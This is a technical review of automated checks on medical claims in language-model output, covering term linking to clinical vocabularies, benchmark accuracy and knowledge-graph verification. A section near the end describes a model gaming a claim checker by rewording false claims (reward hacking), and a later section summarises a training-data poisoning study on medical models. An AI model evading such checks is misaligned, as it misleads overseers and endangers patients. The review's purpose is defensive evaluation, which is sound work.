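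Dilworth and colleagues also tested models trained on SNOMED CT's hierarchy. These were no better than SapBERT at finding the closest broader concept, but they did better when any concept up to four steps further up the hierarchy also counted as correct. The best of them then placed a correct concept among its first five results for 33 of the 100 phrases, compared with 20 for SapBERT. The sample was small and a single person chose the right answers, but even the best of these results is too low for an unsupervised check.

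A language model can use the whole sentence to choose a term, which helps with ambiguous words like "AS". *AskGLP1* (2026) describes a system that collects side effects from patients' online accounts of GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss. An embedding model retrieves the ten closest lowest level terms from MedDRA, and the language model GPT-6 Luna uses the patient's sentences to pick one of them or none. The system left "food noise", a popular name for constant thoughts about food, uncoded and kept the patient's wording. A checker can treat such a phrase as an abstention.

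Language models do much worse when they have to recall the identifier from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models discharge notes with the phrases already marked and asked for the SNOMED CT identifier of each phrase. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 45% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 39% and GPT-5.2 30%. Between 14% and 19% of the identifiers the three models wrote did not exist in the current American release of SNOMED CT. Newer models have since replaced all three.

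Short abbreviations for blood tests produced the most invented identifiers. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and measurements. One of these codes did mean MCV, but another meant the largest dimension of a tumour. Many of the other invented identifiers were easy to detect. Unlike a MedDRA code, a SNOMED CT identifier ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, and nearly all the malformed identifiers had the wrong check digit.

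The accuracy figures call for some caution because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing linker, and they used that linker to produce much of the answer key. Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable choices that the linker did not make. This problem does not affect the count of non-existent identifiers, which depends only on the SNOMED CT release.

When the models chose from five retrieved candidates instead, each invented at most one identifier. They still scored far below KIRI, a dictionary-based program trained on the same answer key. This may be partly because Born and colleagues retrieved candidates by comparing each phrase only with the concepts' fully specified names, not their synonyms, which makes it hard to find the right concept for an abbreviation.

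### How often the match is wrong

*Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition run by the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) to match patients' descriptions of side effects to MedDRA terms. The descriptions came from a forum where patients review their medicines. Each program received a post with one description marked and had to rank the most suitable of 74,359 MedDRA terms. For example, the right term for "not able to remember things like whether I had done something" was "Memory impairment".

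The final test had only 83 items, and the organisers chose descriptions whose spelling was unlike that of MedDRA terms or earlier examples. The scores therefore measure how well linkers handle unfamiliar wording, not how well they would do on an average report. The table compares the two winning teams with the organisers' two reference programs.

| Program | Right term ranked first | Right term in first five | Right term in first ten |
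|---|---|---|---|
| MonoLink | 39.8% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| NoviceTrio | 34.9% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| SapBERT alone | 32.5% | 66.3% | 73.5% |
| BM25 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 16.9% |

Embeddings clearly beat word matching. The winners' lead over SapBERT is much less certain, since the difference between MonoLink's 33 correct items and SapBERT's 27 was not statistically significant. The answer key may also have favoured SapBERT slightly, because the organisers helped annotators search the large vocabulary by showing them suggestions from several linkers, including SapBERT.

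Most teams had scored far higher in a practice round with more familiar material. One team's score fell from 80% in practice to 18% in the final test. In the practice round, about 16% of the right answers were concepts absent from the labelled examples, compared with 72% in the final test. Mollá and colleagues also suspect that some language models had seen the practice answers in their training data. A developer who tests a linker on phrases like those it trained on can therefore get an accuracy estimate that is several times too high.

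MonoLink's difficulty lies in choosing between similar terms. The program, described by Douglas (2025) in *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025*, gathers up to 400 candidate concepts using spelling and three embedding models. A second model narrows them down, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranks the remaining terms with MedDRA's coding rules in its instructions. The right term was among the first five for 65 of the 83 items, so the program usually came close but chose a similar term instead. In one case, six of its first ten terms belonged to a single UMLS concept, urinary retention. Douglas concludes that the program can produce a useful shortlist but is not accurate enough to code reports without human oversight.

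NoviceTrio had similar trouble. Naskar, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding* that their program first combined several simpler methods and ranked the right term first in 19% of cases. Two rounds of reordering by commercial language models raised this to 35%. The program still had to choose between terms such as "Night sweats" and "Night sweat".

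Programs that link discharge notes to SNOMED CT must also find the mentions to link. SNOMED International sponsored a competition on this task that ended in 2024. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's dataset of 272 notes, in which six annotators with clinical backgrounds made about 75,000 links.

The competition scored each concept by "intersection over union". This is the number of characters that both the program and the annotators linked to the concept, divided by the number that at least one of them linked to it. Suppose the annotators linked "CT head", which has seven characters including the space, to a scan of the head. A program that linked only "CT" to that concept would score 2/7, or 0.29. A program that linked the phrase to a different concept would score 0. The final score is the average over all concepts.

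KIRI won with 0.42. On a later version of the benchmark, KIRI's approach scores 0.46, and SNO-PI was in first place in October 2026 with 0.54. The score is an average that gives a concept that occurs once as much weight as one that occurs hundreds of times, so 0.54 is not the share of mentions that SNO-PI gets right. Rare concepts are the hardest, and SNO-PI scores 0.66 when common concepts count for more.

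Davidson and colleagues examined 1,260 concepts on which all three prize-winning programs scored below 0.1. Most of these concepts had few training examples. The programs overlooked 43% of the relevant text and linked another 42% to the wrong concept. Yet all three scored above 0.95 on a quarter of the concepts. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how well a linker will handle a particular term, and a developer should test the terms that matter most to the check.

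### How far trained coders agree

All these scores treat a human choice as the right answer, but some of those choices are plainly wrong. In the ALTA training data, Douglas found "mood swings" coded as "Pain in fingers" and weakness in the calves coded as "Flatulence". He corrected 99 of about 5,000 labels.

Matching is harder when several terms may be defensible. In the SNOMED CT dataset, annotators usually linked "stable" to "Patient's condition stable", but 15 times they linked it to "Symptom not changed", which none of the prize-winning programs ever chose correctly. Davidson and colleagues note that the concepts annotators used for such phrases are similar in meaning and often interchangeable. A program that picks the more common concept in such cases will lose points even though it hasn't misread the note.

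To measure how consistent the annotators were, Davidson and colleagues gave them some of the same notes and divided the number of links that two annotators had in common by the number that either had made. The average was 0.85. Two people who each made 100 links would reach that figure if they agreed on 92, since 92 / (100 + 100 − 92) = 0.85. The organisers treat 0.85 as the highest score a program could reach.

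Studies of other coding tasks have produced very different figures:

- *MedDRA, clinical trials.* A review, *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, found only one study that compared coders. Two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of the adverse events, and experts judged 8% of the coding medically inaccurate.
- *SNOMED CT, research forms.* Three professional coding companies agreed on the main concept for only 33% of items, according to an earlier study that *CUILESS2016* discusses. The two closest companies agreed on 44%.
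- *MedDRA, patients' own reports.* In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, an expert reviewer from the FDA judged 97% of 3,234 existing codes appropriate.

The last figure is so high partly because the reviewer only had to decide whether a given code was acceptable, whereas the coders in the other two studies each had to choose from the whole vocabulary. Two coders can choose different terms that a reviewer would accept, so a linker that matches one coder's choices 70% of the time may produce acceptable codes more often than that. An evaluation of a checker should measure whether each code is acceptable as well as whether it is identical to the key.

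Part of the disagreement comes from habit. Songsiritat found that annotators had linked every occurrence of the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others. A program can raise its score by learning such habits without getting better at identifying what the patient has.

### Harmless and harmful errors

Choosing "Night sweat" instead of "Night sweats" does no harm to a check that groups the two together. A broader term is often harmless too. In Songsiritat's example, a program picks "Renal calculus" (kidney stone) when the answer key has "Staghorn calculus", a particular kind of kidney stone. The benchmark scores this answer zero, the same as an unrelated disease. The broader term is good enough for checking whether the patient has kidney stones, but it may not be for checking whether the patient needs a particular operation, because the treatment can depend on the kind of stone.

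Remaki and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to link phrases in Spanish case reports to SNOMED CT, adding training sentences written by another language model. The model's answer exactly matched the answer key for 67% of the phrases. They then used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers that differed.

| Relation to the right concept | Share of answers |
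|---|---|
| Correct, including identical answers | 72.6% |
| Too broad | 11.0% |
| Too narrow | 5.9% |
| Unrelated | 10.5% |

By this count, just under a third of the answers that differed from the key were unrelated to the right concept. The split is rough, because GPT-5.2 agreed with a clinician on only 66% of 150 sampled disagreements. An answer that is too narrow can be more serious than one that is too broad, because it adds a detail that is not in the text. If a letter mentions only a kidney stone and the linker records a staghorn stone, a later check will rely on something the doctor never wrote.

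The most obvious harmful error is linking a term to an unrelated concept. Reading "AS" as a heart valve disease when the patient has a spinal disease changes every later check on that patient. Losing a negation is just as serious, and these benchmarks cannot detect it. The SNOMED CT dataset's annotators did not record whether a finding was present or absent, so a program that links "fever" in "no fever" to the concept Fever is scored as correct. A checker that uses only that link would conclude that the patient had a fever.

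SNOMED CT has separate concepts for a few absent findings. For example, "Normal abdominal contour" is the counterpart of "Swollen abdomen". Davidson and colleagues recommend linking the text to the ordinary finding and recording its absence in a separate label, because this works for every finding. A checker would need similar labels for a relative's illness or one the patient had years ago.

People also find it harder to assign such labels than to name the condition. For *Mapping multimorbidity in individuals with schizophrenia and bipolar disorders*, pairs of annotators labelled 6,300 mentions of 21 physical illnesses in patients' records. They agreed on the condition 97% of the time, but on its diagnosis label only 83% of the time and on its status label only 78%. A linker's score for naming conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle the words around them.

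### How linking errors affect the verdict

A check on a claim such as "naproxen can cause stomach ulcers" needs more than one correct link. The software first extracts the claim from the model's answer, and then links both "naproxen" and "stomach ulcers". Suppose it extracts 95% of claims correctly and links each term correctly 90% of the time, and that errors at each step are independent. The share of claims that reach the check intact is:

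0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695, or about 77%

Out of 1,000 claims, about 230 would arrive with at least one error before the software consulted any medical facts. For 95% of claims to arrive intact, each of the three steps would need to be right about 98.3% of the time. If the linker were right only 67% of the time, as Remaki and colleagues' program was when scored on identical answers, 43% of claims would arrive intact.

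Errors at different steps are unlikely to be fully independent. A note full of abbreviations can cause errors at every step, and when errors fall on the same claims, they affect fewer claims overall. With the original rates, the share of claims without errors could range from 75%, if no two errors affected the same claim, to 90%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

The same wrong link can cause a false alarm or a missed error, depending on what the model writes. Suppose a doctor's letter uses "AS" for ankylosing spondylitis, but the linker links it to aortic stenosis. If the model's summary correctly says "ankylosing spondylitis", the concepts differ and the check raises a false alarm. If the summary wrongly says "aortic stenosis", the concepts match and the check misses the error. If the summary copies "AS", the linker may make the same mistake in both texts, and the check gives the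 right verdict by luck.

A wrong link can also lead to a wrong verdict when software checks claims against a knowledge graph. If the linker mistakes the drug in a false claim for one that would make the claim true, the software will find a supporting entry and pass the claim. If it mistakes the drug in a true claim for one that the graph lists as having the opposite effect, the software will flag the claim.

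Abstaining on doubtful links reduces both kinds of error. Remaki and colleagues' program gives each link a confidence score, and they tried accepting only links that scored above 0.9. Their figures imply the following results for 1,000 phrases.

| | Right links | Wrong links | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every link | 670 | 330 | 0 |
| Accept only confident links | 619 | 147 | 234 |

The threshold removed more than half of the wrong links and only 51 of the right ones. It works less well for claims with two terms, because the software has to abstain if either link fails the threshold. If the two links failed independently, it would abstain on about 41% of such claims. Roughly a third of the remaining claims would still contain a wrong link, so a stricter threshold does not make up for a weak linker.

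## Paraphrase, misspelling and deliberate rewording

A linker that works well on familiar phrases may fail when a model words the same content differently. Suppose a doctor's letter contains the sentence "The patient took naproxen and developed nausea." A model's version of it can differ in three ways:

- *The sentence changes but the terms stay.* "Nausea developed after the patient took naproxen."
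- *A term changes but the meaning stays.* "The patient took Naprosyn and felt queasy." Naprosyn is a brand of naproxen. Misspellings also belong here.
- *The wording stays close but the meaning changes.* "The patient took naproxen and developed no nausea."

A good check would accept the new word order, the brand name and "queasy", and would flag "no nausea".

### New sentences with the same terms

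Changing only the sentence structure should have little effect on a check that compares concepts, because a linker can find the same concepts in both versions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested this with FAITH, a program that splits a medical answer into claims and scores each one against a knowledge graph. They took answers from five language models and had GPT-4o write ten rewordings of each. For each set of rewordings, they calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

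FAITH's coefficient of variation averaged 0.014. At that rate, scores for an answer with a mean of 0.50 would typically vary by about 0.007. The coefficient for BLEU-4, which scores an answer by the short runs of words it shares with a reference answer, averaged 0.910. Part of that gap arises because calculating the coefficient involves dividing by the mean, which gives large values when scores are close to zero, as BLEU-4 scores for free text often are. FAITH's scores did distinguish the five models, so its stability doesn't come from giving every answer the same score.

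GPT-4o had instructions to vary sentence structure, pronouns and prepositions but preserve medical terminology and relationships, so the test provides no evidence about synonyms, lay phrases or misspellings. FAITH does match some variants through the UMLS, such as the spellings "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood). When it cannot match a term, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the answer's score. An answer can therefore score higher because FAITH failed to match a term in a false claim.

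Even rewording that preserves meaning can change the results of other kinds of check. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) examined six programs that score summaries for accuracy, and the scores of all six shifted to some degree when summaries were reworded. One program consistently failed on summaries rewritten as logically equivalent negations, such as replacing "present" with "not absent".

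### Brand names and misspellings

Drug names are the simplest case of a changed term because RxNorm records the ingredients in each brand. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports how often chatbots used each name when giving mental health advice. The table includes only answers that named the drug.

| Drug (brand) | Person asking | Answers with the brand name | Answers with only the brand name |
|---|---|---|---|
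| Sertraline (Zoloft) | Clinician | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | Patient | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | Clinician | 67.1% | 7.8% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | Patient | 85.0% | 33.0% |

The last column matters most for a check, because an answer that gives both names still matches a list of generic names. Software that searches only for generic names would almost always find sertraline, but it would miss lisdexamfetamine in a third of the answers to patients.

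Language models themselves can be sensitive to the choice of name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used RxNorm to replace generic drug names with brand names in medical exam questions. Physicians reviewed the name pairs and removed replacements that made a question inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 1–10% depending on the model, with an average drop of 4%. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

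The larger models could match brands to generics more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so failure to match the names does not explain the drop. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions, which mostly use generic names. The experiment used models from 2024 and did not test a vocabulary check. Its results are still some reason to look up drug names in RxNorm, which always links Advil to ibuprofen, before asking a second model for a judgement.

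Misspellings are harder to handle because a name missing from a dictionary may be either a misspelling or a correctly spelled new drug. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) reports one such misspelling, "Zorfan" for Zofran, in nursing home data.

Adding synonyms to a check can be worthwhile even if it barely changes the average score. *CHI* (2026) describes a measure of invented content in summaries. Matching terms through the UMLS improved the named-entity part of the score for 88% of 50 biomedical articles. The gain averaged 0.007 but reached 0.11 on text with many synonyms.

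### Lay phrases and the VeriSim verifier

A longer list of synonyms would not resolve a phrase such as "my blood pressure pill", because it could refer to several drugs. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) includes a verifier for this kind of wording. VeriSim tests medical chatbots by having a language model play a patient with a fixed medical record. The simulated patient may be forgetful, anxious or unfamiliar with medical terms, but must not invent symptoms or drugs. The verifier checks each reply in four steps.

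1. A language model splits the reply into separate medical claims.
2. An embedding model retrieves the five closest names from an index of about 100,000 UMLS entries.
3. The software adds what it has stored about each entry, such as a drug's class, the conditions it treats, and whether it is in this patient's record.
4. A language model compares this evidence with the record and passes or rejects the claim.

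In one example, the patient's record lists metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, and no diabetes. The closest entry to "blood pressure pill" is "Antihypertensive therapy", with a similarity of 0.58, which is not in the record. Metoprolol is less similar, at 0.53, but it is in the record and treats high blood pressure, so the verifier accepts the claim. The closest entry to "diabetes pill" is metformin, at 0.68, but neither it nor any other diabetes drug is in the record, so the verifier rejects the claim. A search for the exact words would have rejected both phrases, and Mansouri and colleagues expect that a language model without such evidence would accept both.

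A physician and a nurse labelled 200 claims, of which 79 were invented and 121 were supported by the record. The verifier caught 71 of the invented claims and wrongly rejected 5 of the supported ones, so 93% of its alarms were justified (precision) and it caught 90% of the inventions (recall). All five false alarms were colloquial phrases whose retrieved entries had nothing in common with the record. All eight misses were inventions that shared a drug class or body site with something in the record. The comparison that accepts "blood pressure pill" for metoprolol can also accept a similar drug that the patient never took.

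These figures come from an easier task than checking general medical advice, since the verifier has one patient's complete record and only needs to decide whether a claim fits it. The verifier also passes any claim whose similarity to every entry is below 0.55, on the assumption that the claim is too vague to check. This is sensible for "I feel weird", but Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding model was not trained specifically to cover recent slang, so the verifier could also pass a specific claim because it is worded in slang.

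### Strict and loose matching

Every check that tolerates different wording needs a rule for how much difference to allow. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots change a diagnosis because a patient insists on another. They had to decide whether two names meant the same disease, so they compared several embedding models on 17 pairs of names and chose CODER. The table gives some of CODER's distances, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity, so a smaller number means a closer match.

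| Pair | Same disease? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension / high blood pressure | Yes | 0.062 |
| Influenza / flu | Yes | 0.097 |
| Allergic rhinitis / vasomotor rhinitis | No | 0.102 |
| Cerebrovascular accident / stroke | Yes | 0.113 |
| Carpal tunnel syndrome / cubital tunnel syndrome | No | 0.115 |
| Myocardial infarction / heart attack | Yes | 0.148 |
| Hypertension / hypotension | No | 0.190 |
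| Pneumonia / bronchitis | No | 0.192 |

The researchers set the cutoff at 0.15, which accepts all four lay synonyms but also treats two pairs of different diseases as the same. A cutoff of 0.10 would remove both mistakes but reject "stroke" and "heart attack". A cutoff of 0.20 would treat high and low blood pressure as the same. None of the other embedding models separated the synonyms from the pairs of different diseases either. With SapBERT, type 1 and type 2 diabetes were closer together than "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack".

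Manoranjan and colleagues reduced the problem by using embeddings only as a fallback. Their software first tries to link both names to UMLS concepts, accepting only confident links. If it can link both, it compares the concepts, so it treats carpal and cubital tunnel syndrome as different diagnoses. It uses CODER embeddings for names it can't link, such as "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species". Without this fallback, it would have counted many rewordings of such names as new diagnoses. This would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's measured rate of changed diagnoses by 22.2 percentage points on the harder of two sets of cases.

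The matching rule also affects how accurate a model appears to be. Mansouri and colleagues scored the same diagnoses from Qwen 2.5 72B in three ways. Accuracy was 79.1% when they required exact spelling, 84.5% when they compared ICD-10 categories and UMLS concepts, and 86.8% when a language model judged the answers. The second method, which left unresolved cases to a language model, agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 sampled pairs. In the other four, it counted a different condition from the same ICD-10 category as correct.

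Developers cannot simply copy a similarity cutoff from one system to another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), 17.5% of a set of general sentence pairs passed a cutoff of 0.8 with one embedding model, and 84.5% of the same pairs passed with another. A team that changes its embedding model therefore has to choose the cutoff again, preferably using pairs that include dangerous near-matches such as hypertension and hypotension.

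### Small edits that change the meaning

Loose matching is particularly risky when a false statement closely resembles a true one. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) measured this on reports of spine MRI scans, using BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of two texts. Harmless changes to a report's structure lowered the score by 11.5%. Paraphrasing and reversing a negation each lowered it by 6.6%, and swapping one location in the body for another lowered it by only 5.3%. No cutoff on such a score could reliably flag the wrong locations without also flagging many acceptable rewordings.

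Comparing concepts instead of embeddings does not solve this. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes errors that researchers planted in clinical notes. In one, they moved a sentence word for word from the doctor's assessment and plan into the patient's history. This could make a proposed treatment look like one the patient had already received, even though the note still contained the same words and medical concepts. ROUGE, another word-overlap score, hardly changed for the planted errors but fell when the researchers deleted text at random.

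*MedFabric* (2026) tested single-word changes to medical statements. A program can check numbers and words such as "higher" and "lower" against the source passage almost mechanically. Replacing one protein with a similar one is harder to detect, and a change from "with" to "without" is the hardest. Any of these edits can go undetected if the software retrieves the wrong passage for comparison.

An invented drug name can also resemble a real one. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) joined made-up stems to real drug endings to create names such as "dimicillin", which sounds like a penicillin. The language models they tested often described these as real drugs, and some models with medical training did so most readily. A strict search of RxNorm would find no entry for "dimicillin", but a search that tolerates spelling differences might match it to a real antibiotic and accept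 it. A person should therefore review any approximate match in a drug check.

### Rewording to pass a check

In none of these experiments did a system choose its wording in order to pass. Such a choice would make misses more likely, because the system could keep whichever wording worked. Suppose a check misses a false claim in 10% of its possible wordings. If a system tries ten wordings and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

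1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or about 65%

The true chance would probably be lower, since some false claims are easy to catch however a model words them. But the error rate on ordinary text would still be an underestimate.

Training can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. If a developer rewards a model whenever the check flags nothing, training reinforces both accurate statements and wording that the linker cannot match. Learning to use such wording is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The risk is greatest if the check passes or ignores claims it cannot match, because obscure wording then carries no penalty.

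Direct tests of deliberate rewording against vocabulary checks are lacking. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a similar gap for general measures of factual accuracy. Its experiments tested whether scores fall as answers get worse, but not whether someone could manipulate the scores without changing the facts. The paper notes that a measure can do well on the first test and still be open to manipulation.

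A direct test would start with claims that clinicians know to be false and reward a system for rewording them to pass the check. The clinicians would confirm that each reworded claim was still false, and the researchers would report how the miss rate grew with the number of attempts. Without such results, a developer can at least record unmatched claims as abstentions, give no reward for them, and have people review a sample. If abstentions rise during training while alarms fall, the model may be learning to avoid the check instead of making fewer errors.

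## Checking stated relations against a knowledge graph

A statement can be false even when a linker matches every term in it correctly. In the claim that naproxen treats stomach ulcers, both terms are real and only the relation is wrong. To catch such an error, software can look up the relation in a knowledge graph. Comparing the statement with a retrieved passage of text may not be enough. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) notes that a poorly chosen passage can support the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections.

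### From a sentence to a verdict

A typical check against a knowledge graph has five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims of the form subject, relation, object, also called triplets. "Naproxen, which doctors use for stomach ulcers, can cause nausea" contains two: "naproxen, treats, stomach ulcer" and "naproxen, causes, nausea".
2. Link each subject and object to a concept in the graph.
3. Look for the stated relation between the two concepts. Some programs also accept a path, which is a chain of relations that runs through other concepts.
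4. Score how well the relation or path fits the claim.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, and pass or flag the claim.

The software has to match the relation as well as the terms. A graph has a fixed set of relations, such as "may treat" and "may cause", so the software has to map "is recommended for" to "may treat". It also has to keep the direction of the relation, because "ulcers cause bleeding" and "bleeding causes ulcers" contain the same terms and the same relation.

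A developer must also decide what happens when the graph has no matching relation. The program can mark the claim as false, accept it unless something contradicts it, or abstain. This choice largely determines whether the check raises false alarms or misses false claims.

### A screen for poisoned medical models

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used a knowledge graph to screen models that had learned false medical information. Data poisoning means planting false material in a model's training text. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 fake medical articles that gave harmful advice or played down the risks of treatments, at a total cost of under $100. They replaced small parts of The Pile, a public training dataset that includes web pages of unverified origin, with these articles. They then trained models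 from scratch and reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote.

Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with text from fake articles made a 4-billion-parameter model significantly more likely to write harmful text. The model was trained on about 105 billion tokens, so the replaced text came to about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful responses at 4.8%.

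The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks, which included exam questions and questions about medical research, so a hospital that chose a model by these scores would not have noticed the poisoning. Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, adding relevant research abstracts to its prompts, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an ordinary chatbot.

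The screen uses BIOS, a knowledge graph that a program compiled from the medical papers and abstracts in PubMed. Alber and colleagues kept only one name for each concept, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4 extracts triplets from a passage.
2. An embedding model called MedCPT finds the closest concepts and relations in the graph. If there is an exact match, the program discards the inexact ones.
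3. The program looks for the resulting triplet in the graph. If the triplet is missing, the verdict is "false".
4. If the statement was negative, the program reverses the verdict.

The last step was necessary because the embedding model tended to match negative relations to positive ones. For example, it matched "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding) to "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph rightly has no such entry, so the verdict was "false", and reversing it gave the correct answer. But if a treatment works and the graph doesn't list it, the reversal will make the program accept a statement that the treatment does not work.

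The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1-score of 85.7%. Its precision was 80.3%, so about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. Most of the test passages were harmful, which makes these figures look better than they are. Together with the accuracy of 78.1% reported in the supplement, they imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The table below compares the screen with a version that uses the UMLS as its graph, and with flagging every passage. The last column and the bottom row follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

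| Screen | Precision | Harmful passages caught | F1-score | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS graph | 80.3% | 91.9% | 85.7% | about 56% |
| UMLS graph | 72.1% | 94.5% | 81.8% | about 92% |
| Flag every passage | about 71% | 100% | about 83% | 100% |

By F1-score, the screen was only slightly better than flagging every passage, and the UMLS version was slightly worse. If one passage in a hundred were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be harmful. Harmless text from a better model might trigger fewer false alarms than text from these small research models, but the false alarm rate would have to fall a great deal before staff could review every flagged passage.

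Many of these alarms probably occur because the screen calls every missing triplet false. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, because it treats the graph as a complete record of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers took true triplets directly from the graph and made false ones by shuffling their parts. The screen caught 98.8% of the false triplets and raised no false alarms. So the lookup works almost perfectly when the graph contains every true statement. In real passages, some true statements are missing from the graph, and extraction or matching changes others.

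The UMLS did badly because it contains few of the relations that doctors use. The researchers estimated that it captured only about 11% of the true relations. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats appendicitis.

NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says that the screen works with any model, runs in near-real time and is easy to deploy on consumer hardware. But the researchers used GPT-4 to extract the triplets for the published results, so anyone who wants to run the whole screen locally has to replace GPT-4 and measure the accuracy again.

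### Scoring a path instead of a single fact

A program can avoid some of these false alarms by accepting indirect connections. FAITH, whose scores stayed stable when GPT-4o reworded its input, does this with a 2025 release of the UMLS, which has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations. GPT-4o extracts the claims, guided by five examples from clinicians. FAITH then links the two terms in each claim to UMLS concepts and finds only the shortest path between them, because there are too many paths to examine them all.

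The claim's score depends on the path:

score = S / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

S measures how closely the relations on the path resemble the relation in the claim, using the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. Each of the n steps on the path has a penalty c, so longer paths usually score lower. The penalty for a step is g / u. The value u is higher when the step's relation and the claim's relation often occur together in the graph. The value g increases the penalty for steps that lead to very general concepts, because almost anything can be connected through a concept such as "disease". It equals e^(100 × PageRank), where PageRank measures how central a concept is in the graph. This increase does not apply to the last step, so its g is 1.

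Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. The scores for three possible paths would be:

- *A direct relation.* 0.8 / 1 = 0.80
- *One obscure concept in between.* 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.40
- *One very central concept in between, with a PageRank of 0.01.* 0.8 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.22

Few concepts are central enough for the penalty to matter. In the standard version of PageRank, the values for all concepts add up to 1, so the average for 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003. At that value, g is almost exactly 1.

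FAITH scores a whole answer by averaging the scores of its claims, which can hide a dangerous mistake. If nine claims score 0.6 and one scores 0, the answer scores 0.54, the same as an answer whose ten claims all score 0.54. A reviewer looking for errors therefore needs the scores of the individual claims.

### How FAITH compared with clinicians

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 British clinicians with at least five years' experience. Each graded five answers to medical exam questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and at least two clinicians graded each answer. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official answer key. The correlation with the clinicians' grades was 0.696 for FAITH's scores and 0.081 for the word-overlap score BLEU-4, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

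A correlation of 0.696 means that FAITH's scores account for about half of the variation in the grades (0.696² = 0.48). The sample was small, with at most 48 different answers (16 questions and three sources of answers), and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Some of the correlation may reflect general differences between the sources, since the clinicians ranked the official answers highest and Llama 3.1's lowest. In a second test, on 345 summaries of clinical trials that experts had already assessed, the correlation was 0.61.

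The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each answer that they had given less than full marks for factual accuracy. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. This result would be more impressive if the answers contained many claims, because five random picks would include the marked claim 25% of the time in an answer with 20 claims, but 83% of the time in an answer with six.

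FAITH has no natural cutoff between true and false. When Zhou and colleagues used it to hold back unreliable answers, they set the threshold by rank, rejecting the lowest-scoring 5% to 50%. This made the remaining GPT-4o answers more accurate, and it worked better than rejecting the answers the model was least certain about. But a threshold set by rank rejects the same share of answers regardless of how good the model is.

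The researchers tested how much FAITH depends on the quality of its graph, the UMLS, by separately deleting 20% of the relations, deleting 20% of the concepts, and adding 20% more relations at random. Deleting concepts and adding random relations each made FAITH's results worse, but the researchers report no such loss from deleting relations.

The graph's structure may explain this. FAITH can often find another route between two concepts when one relation is missing, but it cannot check any claim about a missing concept. A false relation does wider damage because the shortcut it creates can raise the scores of claims about many other pairs of concepts.

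FAITH's tolerance of missing relations is also a reason for caution. If a claim still scores well after its supporting fact is deleted from the graph, the score was measuring something other than that fact. The test cannot show how often this happened, because randomly deleting 20% of the relations leaves most supporting facts in place.

### Why a short path does not make a claim true

A short path shows that two concepts are associated. It does not show that they are related in the way the claim says. Consider the false claim that naproxen treats stomach ulcers. A medical graph could contain this path:

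naproxen → treats → pain → is a symptom of → stomach ulcer

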